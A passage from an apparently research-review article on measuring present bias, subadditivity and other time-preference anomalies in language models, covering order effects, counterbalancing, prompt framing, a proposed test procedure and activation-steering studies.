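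The version with compounded amounts offers $500 now, $600 in 12 months and $720 in 24 months. Anyone with consistent preferences who prefers $720 to $500 must also prefer $600 to $500 or $720 to $600. So in a group of consistent people, the share who wait the full two years can't exceed the sum of the shares who wait in each year. If 20 per cent wait in the first year and 25 per cent in the second, at most 45 per cent should choose $720 over $500. A rate of 60 per cent would be subadditive, and no mixture of patient and impatient people with consistent preferences could explain it. Random choice wouldn't produce this anomaly, because about 50 per cent would wait in each year and over the full two years, well below the limit of 100 per cent.

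For repeated runs of a single model, the strong test is more sensitive. The model is subadditive if it chooses the sooner option in most runs for each half of the interval but waits in most runs for the whole interval.

### Thirty models and 960 prompts

Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran the fullest check of how stable models' choices about time are. They gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Waiting for the larger sum is equivalent to a return of about 18, 33 or 40 per cent a year, respectively. A tenth of the prompts set no time horizon. In the rest, the model was instructed to choose what would bring the greatest benefit within a horizon ranging from one month to 50 years.

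Each combination of ten horizons and three sums appeared in both orders, with two sets of labels (a and b, or x and y) and in eight settings, for a total of 960 prompts per model. The settings varied the role (a household head, an individual or a committee), the instructions about reasoning, and the emphasis on trade-offs or long-term thinking. All 28,800 answers were usable.

The table shows how often five of the models chose the ten-year payment when the prompt set no deadline.

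| Model | Six-month option listed first | Ten-year option listed first | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% | 96% |

Haiku and Sonnet mostly picked whichever option came second, although they look moderately patient overall. The other three preferred to wait in both orders.

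Order effects also depended on the question. The next table gives the percentage of prompt pairs in which the model made the same choice after the options swapped places.

| Deadline | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 6 months | 73% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 years | 65% | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
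| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 98% | 73% |

With a two-year deadline, only the $20,000 can arrive in time, so there is a correct answer. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 always chose the first option listed. This fixed habit gave it 50 per cent accuracy for deadlines of one to five years, which could be mistaken for uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored about 100 per cent. Most of the open-weight models with around four billion parameters or fewer scored below 50 per cent.

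The Claude models chose the early payment for every deadline under ten years and the late one at ten. Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute this success to a simple cut-off, but these choices aren't enough to show that, because the late payment arrives at exactly ten years and a model that reasoned perfectly would switch at the same point. The smaller Claude models provide better evidence for their view, since they went back to following the order of the options when the deadline was 20 to 50 years and both payments could arrive in time.

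Labels mattered less than order. Switching from a and b to x and y changed few answers when the deadline matched one of the payment dates, though several models became less stable between one and five years. The size of the later sum made little difference to most models, often because they already chose to wait almost every time. GPT-5.4, however, waited in 62.5 per cent of prompts for $100,000 but in all of them for the larger sums. Changing the setting shifted some models' results by more than 20 percentage points and others' hardly at all. A committee setting or a mention of trade-offs made most models more accurate, while presenting the decision as a personal choice made them less accurate.

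This study doesn't test for present bias, because it never shifts the payment dates. Its main lesson for such a test is that a model can ignore the order of the options in one question and choose by order alone in the next. An order-bias score measured on other questions therefore can't rule out an order effect in the pair used to test for present bias.

### When counterbalancing hides the problem

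Researchers usually deal with order effects by showing each option first in half of the prompts. The resulting average can mislead, because a model that always picks the first option will choose each option exactly half the time and seem to have balanced preferences (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026, *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*).

In one experiment, nine models answered 18 dilemmas about values 40 times each, 20 times with the options labelled A and B and 20 times with the labels swapped. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times. An item is called locked if the model's most common letter stays the same after the swap. An indifferent model would also seem locked on about 34 per cent of items by chance, which is below half because an exact 10–10 split doesn't count. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas and Opus 4.8 on 11, both more than chance would explain. Claude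 Sonnet 5 was locked on nine, which might be chance.

A lock on one answer letter can create a false anomaly even in a counterbalanced test. Suppose a model always takes $500 now over $600 in 12 months, but always answers B when both payments are postponed, whichever option B labels. Its rate of choosing the sooner option falls from 100 to 50 per cent. Half of its answer pairs show present bias and none show future bias, so McNemar's test gives a highly significant result, even though the model has shown no preference for waiting. The strong test doesn't count this case, because the rate doesn't fall below 50 per cent.

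Researchers disagree about whether models follow an option's position or its letter. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites one study in which the letter matters more than the position, and another that randomised the order of the options and still found a preference for "A" in 43 models. Separating the two effects in a two-option question takes four prompts, with each option in each position under each letter, whereas counterbalancing the order alone takes two.

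Not every study finds a large effect of position. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), 17 models chose among ten responses to each of 2,182 cultural dilemmas, and the overall effect was negligible by the usual standard. But this result pools all the models, so opposite position preferences in different models could cancel out. For some cultural groups, the models chose the first position more than 15 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for an even spread. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports that harmless changes to the prompt can strengthen or weaken the effects of position and alphabetical order.

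Random order also controls for order effects less well than balanced order when there are few trials. *Sparks of Rationality* shows each combination of sums and delay twice, in random order. If each order is an independent coin toss, half of the combinations will, on average, appear in the same order both times.

### Earlier answers and equivalent wordings

A model that can see its previous answers may try to be consistent with them, or explain why it hasn't been. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked a model why it had switched to waiting for 20 cents once the earlier payment fell to 16, it used the list in its reasoning, describing its choices in questions one to four and presenting the fifth as the point where waiting became worthwhile. Lists can affect people's choices too. O'Donoghue and colleagues review experiments in which participants chose the safer gamble more often when a choice was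 presented alone than when it was a row in a list. None of these studies tests a model on the same money questions with and without its earlier answers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) isolated each answer by starting a new session for every prompt, keeping no history and checking that there was no system prompt (background instructions that the user may not see). The models faced an imaginary vote in which option A was safe and option B was fatal unless at least half of the voters chose it. Wang and Zhang described the vote in two ways, with almost exactly the same consequences. Claude models chose B in 3 of 40 runs under one description and 39 of 40 under the other. The shift was 65 percentage points for GPT models and 18 for Grok models, though the Grok shift was not statistically significant.

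Such large effects are a concern for the delay-speedup test, which works by varying the wording. With only one delay sentence and one speedup sentence, a researcher can't tell whether a model is reacting to the expected payment date or to some other difference between the sentences. Using several paraphrases of each would help. For present bias, the two questions should be identical except for the dates.

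### Single runs and short answers

At a temperature of zero, a tiny change in preference can look like a complete reversal. If moving the dates lowers a model's probability of choosing the sooner reward from 51 to 49 per cent, a single run of each question will show present bias. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used a temperature of zero for their discounting questionnaire and note that behaviour at higher temperatures may differ. Researchers can't set the temperature of some models, as Won and colleagues found with Opus 4.8.

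A handful of runs is not much better than one for telling a preference from noise. Wang and Zhang ran each description five times per model, and a model with no preference would split 5–0 or 4–1, in one direction or the other, in 37.5 per cent of sets of five. Even with 40 runs, the margin of error around a 50 per cent result is about 16 points.

The length of the answer can also change the result. Opus 4.8 had 11 of 18 items locked when Won and colleagues ran it through Anthropic's command-line program, 7 when they accessed it directly, and 4 when they also enabled reasoning. With reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's locked items fell from 18 to 4. But a model doesn't always reason when reasoning is enabled. Even at the highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 reasoned on only 127 of 720 prompts, compared with 598 for Sonnet 5. In a later comparison at one setting, Opus reasoned on 21 per cent of the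 prompts in Korean and 78 per cent of the same prompts in English.

Written reasoning also adds a source of error, because the final answer may contradict it. Qwen3-4B was asked to choose between $14 today and $280 in 19 days. It wrote that it would prefer the $14, explained why, and then answered "later". A researcher who records only the final answer will count this as patience. Malberg and colleagues let each model reason freely and then used another prompt to extract the option it had chosen, which at least separates the decision from the format of the reply.

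### Familiar questions and assigned roles

Choices such as $100 now or $110 later appear in many textbooks, often with an explanation of how people answer. In the conversation about 20 cents, the model explained its switch by describing what "humans tend to" value, and later mentioned hyperbolic discounting. This shows that the model connected the question with research on people, but doesn't prove that it was repeating a textbook answer. Changing the sums can help test whether a model is doing so. The pair $470 and $564 has the same 20 per cent premium as $500 and $600, but is much less likely to appear in a published experiment. If a model shows present bias only with the famous numbers, memory is the more likely explanation.

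Assigning a model a role can change its answers in ways that make no financial sense. Qwen3-8B, told to answer as a patient in treatment for heroin use, chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today on the grounds that the delay might help with impulse control. The study's ordinary condition also assigned a role, a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances, so it doesn't show how the model answers without a role.

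Even a general system prompt can change how a model answers. When Won and colleagues added one that described an assistant agent, the average choice rate moved by 17 percentage points for Opus 4.8 and 13 for Sonnet 5. The prompt also stopped Opus from refusing to answer, which Opus had done in 85 of 720 runs without it. If a model refuses one question in a pair more often than the other, leaving out the refusals can create a difference that looks like an anomaly.

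### A procedure for testing present bias

The following design uses about 2,600 short conversations per model. Its numbers of versions and runs are a reasonable minimum for detecting a large effect.

1. Write 30 versions of the question, each with its own sums, setting and phrasing. Avoid famous amounts. Run a small pilot to find the returns at which the model begins to wait, and spread the versions across that range, because a model far from its switching point can't reverse. Ballard and colleagues found that estimates for the same person from different sets of questions often correlate weakly, which is another reason not to rely on one pair.

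2. Give every version an immediate form (now or 12 months) and a postponed form (12 or 24 months). Keep the sums and all other words the same, and don't adjust the amounts to earlier answers.

3. Put each form in four layouts, so that each option appears in both positions and under both letters. Run each layout ten times in a new conversation, at the temperature people normally use. This gives 40 answers per form and 2,400 in all.

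4. Add ten dominance checks, in which one option is better in every respect. Five should offer more money sooner, such as $600 now or $500 in 12 months. The other five should offer different sums on the same date, which will catch a model that looks only at dates. Five runs in each layout make 200 answers. In the human survey, 23.7 per cent of the original respondents failed a single check of this kind, and a similar number of guessers may have passed it by luck. A model that often fails these checks isn't weighing money against time, and its other answers should not count as evidence of an anomaly.

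5. For each form, calculate the share of answers that choose the sooner option, and check whether the most common letter or position stays the same when the options swap. Compare the number of locked forms with the number that chance would produce.

6. Count a version as present-biased if the sooner share is at least 60 per cent in the immediate form and at most 40 per cent in the postponed form. Count the opposite change as future bias. Won and colleagues use the same ten-point margin when they compare models, with a stricter margin of 16 points as a check.

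7. Compare the two counts with an exact binomial test. If nine versions show present bias and one shows future bias, the two-sided probability of so uneven a split by chance is about 2 per cent. Five against two would not be convincing.

The write-up should give both counts, the average change in the sooner share, the number of locked forms, the dominance failures and the refusals. It should also name the exact model, the date, the language, the system prompt, the program used to access the model and the share of runs in which the model reasoned. A second complete run with written reasoning would show whether the result depends on how the model answers. Publishing the prompts and raw answers would let other researchers check whether all the reversals came from two or three of the 30 versions.

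## Where a model's answers to these questions come from

If a model passes every check in this procedure and still shows present bias, the anomaly is genuine, but its cause is unknown. The model may imitate the choices people make in its training text, or repeat textbook findings about how people choose. Particular words or amounts of money may bias it towards one option. It may calculate the return on waiting, accurately or not. Its preferences may also come from later training, in which developers turn a program that continues text into an assistant.

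These explanations predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Present bias | Subadditivity | Delay-speedup asymmetry | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human choices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Anomalies appear even with unusual sums and settings |
| Recall of published findings | Yes | Rarely, since few texts describe it | Sometimes | Anomalies fade when the sums are unfamiliar |
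| Closeness in meaning | Possibly, through the word "now" | No clear prediction | Yes, through words such as "wait" | Answers change with the vocabulary |
| Exact calculation of interest | No | No | No | The model switches near a market interest rate |
| Later training | Depends on the training | Depends on the training | Depends on the training | Versions of one model differ before and after it |

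More than one of these explanations can apply to the same model. For example, later training might teach a model to calculate, but it might still reproduce a textbook answer when a question uses a famous pair of money amounts.

### Imitation and recall

*Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2024) compared Llama 3 70B with two sets of human choices between delayed payments. The probabilities that the model gave to each option accounted for only 3 to 4 per cent of the variation in people's choices. If models imitated people by default, their choices should track human choices more closely than this from question to question.

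The model's internal activity predicted human choices much better. A regression fitted to that activity accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in people's choices on new questions from the larger data set. The activity may simply record the sums and delays, so this result doesn't show that Llama contains a copy of human preferences. A small network trained only on the sums, delays and human choices reached 85 per cent.

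Limited evidence suggests that models recall their answers from training data. Bini and colleagues took their present-bias pair, $100 today or $110 tomorrow, from the standard review by Frederick and colleagues, so it was probably in the training data of any model trained on economics. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the typical human reversal in all 100 runs and Llama 3 70B in 93, while GPT-4 was consistent in all 100. A model would reverse every time if it recalled the textbook result, but also if it always gave the most typical human answer.

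Another experiment by Bini and colleagues shows that published findings can influence a model's answers when they are in the prompt. The researchers told models to act as rational investors, summarised the human errors that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979, and told the models to avoid those errors. On three questions about risk, the share of rational answers was 29 percentage points lower than with the rational-investor instruction alone, and the share of human-like answers was 20 points higher. Prompt length probably doesn't fully explain this, because a four-step decision procedure had no significant effect. Findings that a model recalls from training might have the same effect, but nobody has tested this with delayed payments.

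*Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* found no decimal effect in the models it tested. People show this effect when they are more patient in choosing between sums with odd cents, such as $25.12 and $31.47. Its absence is hard to explain if the models recall research on the effect, and also if they imitate human choices. A model that had absorbed those choices in fine detail should show the effect even if it had never read about it. But people rarely write down choices between such sums, so the training text may contain too few examples to imitate.

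Subadditive discounting would be a better test than present bias, because people show it strongly in some experiments but far fewer texts discuss it. A model that showed present bias only with amounts of money from well-known experiments, and showed no subadditivity, would probably be recalling research. If it showed both effects with unfamiliar amounts, it would seem more likely to be imitating people, as long as it could do the arithmetic.

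### Models that researchers train to imitate people

Some models imitate people because researchers fine-tuned them to do so. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. Zhu and colleagues describe a version of LLaMA-1-65B that Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz fine-tuned on human choices. It predicted people's choices better than traditional psychological formulas. Centaur, a later model, extends the approach to a large collection of psychology experiments.

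Researchers should check whether Centaur's fine-tuning data include the 61-country questionnaire before using the model as evidence about these anomalies. If the data include it, a human-like rate of present bias would mainly show that the fine-tuning worked. Centaur could also have learned patterns that come from the questionnaire's design. For example, amounts carried over between questions limit which reversals can appear.

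If the collection leaves the questionnaire out, Centaur's answers would be a fairer test of whether it can predict how people behave in a new task. They still could not explain the behaviour of ordinary models, which have not had this training. Centaur may be more useful for designing human experiments. A researcher could try the corrected subadditivity questions, which use $720 instead of $700, on Centaur before paying people to answer them.

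### Large sums and words for the future

*Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* offers a different explanation for the magnitude effect. Language models represent text as lists of numbers called embeddings, and phrases with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. The researchers found that the embeddings of large sums of money are closer than those of small sums to the embeddings of words about delay and the future. They propose that this similarity makes the model favour the later option when the sums are large.

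The finding is a correlation, and an obvious reason for it is that large sums appear in text about pensions, mortgages and investments, where people often plan years ahead. A model could also learn from the same text to imitate people who wait for large sums, or to calculate interest when a lot of money is involved. Closeness in meaning might then accompany the magnitude effect without causing it.

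Changing the units would help separate these possibilities. A choice between $500 and a later $550 can be restated as one between 50,000 and 55,000 cents. A model that calculates interest should give the same answer, because the return is still 10 per cent. If large numerals make a model favour the later payment, it should choose that payment more often when the sums are in cents.

A second test is to state the return as a percentage. Anvari, Verdes and Marchiori, in *Percent framing attenuates the magnitude effect in a preference-matching task*, found that people's magnitude effect weakens when the question uses percentages. If stating the return as 10 per cent removed the effect in a model, the presence of a large sum alone could not have caused it, since the sum would still be in the question.

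The word "now" might explain present bias in a model's answers, because it appears only in the question that offers an immediate payment. Replacing "now" with today's date, and the delays with calendar dates, would show how much of the bias depends on that word. An association between the sums and the future cannot explain the bias, because both questions in the pair contain the same sums.

### Arithmetic without language

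Zhu and colleagues also tested whether a model can make human-like choices without training on human text. They trained a small model, with about 10 million parameters, on a million equations such as 0.8 × 1 + 0.8² × 10 = 7.2. The sums and probabilities in the equations appeared about as often as they do in everyday life. The training data contained no sentences or human choices.

The researchers then wrote human choice problems as equations, recorded the model's internal activity and used it in a regression to predict people's choices. The table gives the share of variation in those choices explained. The figures are for questions left out of the fitting, except for the hyperbolic formula, which the researchers fitted to all the data.

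| Basis for the prediction | 221 participants | 12,906 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic model | 57% | 84% |
| Same model, trained with corrupted answers | 55% | 68% |
| Same model, untrained | 15% | 50% |
| Hyperbolic formula | 53% | 36% |

Learning correct arithmetic clearly helped predict people's choices in the larger data set. Zhu and colleagues suggest that human biases may come largely from errors in calculating what an option is worth, which resembles the complexity account of subadditivity. But the small model makes no choices itself. The regression learns from people how to turn the model's 960 internal numbers into a choice, and with so many inputs it beat the hyperbolic formula in the larger data set even when the model was untrained. The result shows that arithmetic training produces numbers that help describe human choices, but it leaves open whether a model trained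 on arithmetic would choose like a person.

The evidence that this model discounts hyperbolically is weaker still. The researchers examined its internal numbers for discount factors from 0.99⁰ to 0.99³⁰, rescaled them to run between 0 and 1, and fitted a hyperbolic curve with k = 0.08, which they note is within the usual human range. But fitting a hyperbolic curve to an exact exponential curve with the same factors, rescaled in the same way, gives a k of about 0.09. The value of k is therefore little evidence of which kind of curve the model has learned.

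Zhu and colleagues set the discount factor at 0.85 a year and give the equivalents as 0.98 a month and 0.99 a day, but the daily figure should be about 0.9996. At 0.99 a day, a payment keeps 74 per cent of its value over 30 days, less than the 85 per cent it keeps over a whole year at the annual factor. If the equations used these figures as written, the researchers built a discount rate that falls with longer delays into the questions.

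The best evidence that larger models calculate their answers comes from *EconEvals*, where models almost always followed an interest rate stated in the prompt and otherwise used rates close to market rates. A model that calculates exactly should show no anomalies. Poor calculation should produce subadditivity, which should fade when the model can write out its working.

### Time preference inside a model

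Researchers can also look for the parts of a model that affect its choices about time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues did this in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with several methods, including activation patching. For activation patching, they ran the model on two prompts that led to different choices, copied the activity of one component from one run into the other, and measured how much this changed the choice. The methods all identified the middle and upper layers, from 17 to 35. One of the largest effects came from an attention component in layer 24 that combines information from different parts of the prompt.

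The model's preference was easiest to read in layer 26, where a simple classifier could tell short-term from long-term answers with 99 per cent accuracy from the layer's activity. But steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's activity to change its preference, worked best at layer 22. There it raised the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4, and the effect was weaker from layer 23 upwards.

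The researchers could also read from these layers how reliable a chain of reasoning was, with over 95 per cent accuracy, so the layers do not only carry information about time. Finding a preference inside a model also does not reveal where it came from, because a model that imitates impatient people needs some internal representation of impatience, just as a model with preferences of its own would.

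*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* gives stronger evidence about meaning. The researchers recorded the activity of Qwen3-32B, with reasoning switched off, on pairs of short-term and long-term answers. One pair contrasted what a team could deliver in 30 days with the position it wanted in ten years. They averaged the differences in activity to get a direction from short-term to long-term, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's activity while it answered questions about money. The table shows the result of the strongest steering at layer 40, averaged over delays from an hour to ten years.

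| Steering | Later sum needed, as a multiple of the sum now | Share choosing the later sum |
|---|---|---|
| Towards short-term | 8.3 | 36% |
| None | 2.7 | 55% |
| Towards long-term | 1.1 | 80% |

Steering with this direction changed how much money the model required for waiting, even though the direction came from answers about short-term and long-term matters rather than choices between sums. Unrelated directions of the same strength had smaller effects that did not consistently match the sign of the steering. The experiment shows a causal link between the language of long-term thinking and patience about money, which the embedding study did not. However, the long-term answers were often also more abstract and less urgent, so the direction may represent abstraction or urgency as well as time. It is also unknown whether large sums alone shift the model's activity in this direction. Comparing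 its activity on questions about $500 and $50,000 would help answer this.

In these results, steering seems to change general impatience more than any special treatment of immediate money. For a quasi-hyperbolic discounter, the multiple needed after t years is 1/(β × δ^t). If steering changed only β, the multiples under short-term and long-term steering would have the same ratio at every delay. Instead, the ratio had a median of 4.9 and exceeded 56 at ten years. But all the questions offered one sum now, so a test of present bias would have to repeat the steering with both dates in the future.

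### When risk and patience move together

In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng and Nguyen identified a direction in models' activity that ordered their choices between lotteries. Steering towards caution raised the models' discount rates, making them less patient, and steering towards risk lowered them. In humans, people who avoid risk tend to be more patient, so a model that imitated this pattern should have become more patient as it became more cautious.

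This counts against the idea that models simply copy how traits go together in people. A plausible alternative is that the models treat a delayed payment as a risky one. If they do, the effect on present bias should depend on the kind of risk, which can be tested.

A respondent with δ = 0.9 would wait for $600 in 12 months rather than take $500 now, because the $600 is worth $540 today. If any promised payment has a 10 per cent chance of failing, however long the delay, the $600 is worth only $486 and the respondent takes the $500. When both dates are a year later, the $500 is worth $405 and the $600 is worth $437, so the respondent waits. The risk has created present bias. If the 10 per cent chance applies to each year of waiting instead, the $600 is still worth $486 in the first question, but in the postponed question the $600 is worth $394 and the $500 is worth $405. The respondent therefore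 takes the $500 both times, which shows more impatience but no present bias.

Leng and Nguyen measured discount rates, which rise in both cases. Researchers could find out which kind of risk, if either, a model's answers reflect by steering it towards caution and then asking it the immediate and postponed questions.

### Size, newness and reasoning

The results of two studies of training seem to conflict. Bini and colleagues found that, on preference questions, newer models gave human-like answers 27 percentage points more often than older ones, and larger models gave rational answers 33 points less often than smaller ones of the same generation. On questions about beliefs, such as estimates of probability, newer and larger models were more rational. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found that models trained to reason choose between gambles much as if they were comparing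 average winnings. Among the leading models, the choices of reasoning models had a correlation of at least 0.86 with choices based on average winnings, compared with less than 0.5 for conversational models.

Both findings can be right because the studies make different comparisons. The first study tested no reasoning models, so its results describe how conversational models changed as they grew and improved. The second compares conversational models with reasoning models, including pairs from the same family such as Qwen3-30B-Instruct and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. It also found that larger models tended to be closer both to people and to the calculator. Growth may therefore make a conversational model more human-like, while training in mathematical reasoning makes it more consistent.

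The cause of the first trend is less certain. Bini and colleagues suspect reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ge and colleagues tested open models after each stage of later training and found that a related method, which also trains models on people's preferences between answers, had no systematic effect. They suggest that reasoning and conversational models begin to differ earlier, when developers train them on example answers. Ge and colleagues' evidence covers only gambles built from three basic pairs, so neither explanation is well established for choices about time.

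Giving a model a role in the prompt changed its answers much less than a difference in size or generation did. Telling a model to act as a rational investor who uses expected utility, a standard rule for choices under risk, raised the share of rational answers to preference questions by 4 percentage points, and telling it to act as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share by about the same amount. Only one of the six preference questions concerned time, and the instruction did not mention a rule for discounting, so a prompt that explained stationarity might do better. Most of the conversational models that Ge and colleagues tested came closer to the calculator with a one-sentence explanation than with a mathematical one, so asking for more mathematics does not always help.

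A question about delayed money, unlike most questions about gambles, leaves out a number needed to answer it, the discount rate. Reasoning training might teach models to be consistent in general, or it might help only when the prompt supplies all the numbers.

Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities by giving the conversational and reasoning versions of the same model the present-bias test, first without a stated interest rate and then with one. If reasoning training makes models more consistent in general, the reasoning version should stop reversing its preferences even without the rate. If the training helps only with calculation, the reversals should stop only when the rate is given. Repeating the test with small and large models would show whether present bias increases with size in the conversational versions, as the first study implies.

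One result from the gambles favours the narrower possibility. Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds with a list of past outcomes, so the models had to work out the odds themselves. Most of the open reasoning models then moved well away from the calculator's choices, but GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed little. The strongest reasoning models may therefore stay consistent even when a number is missing.
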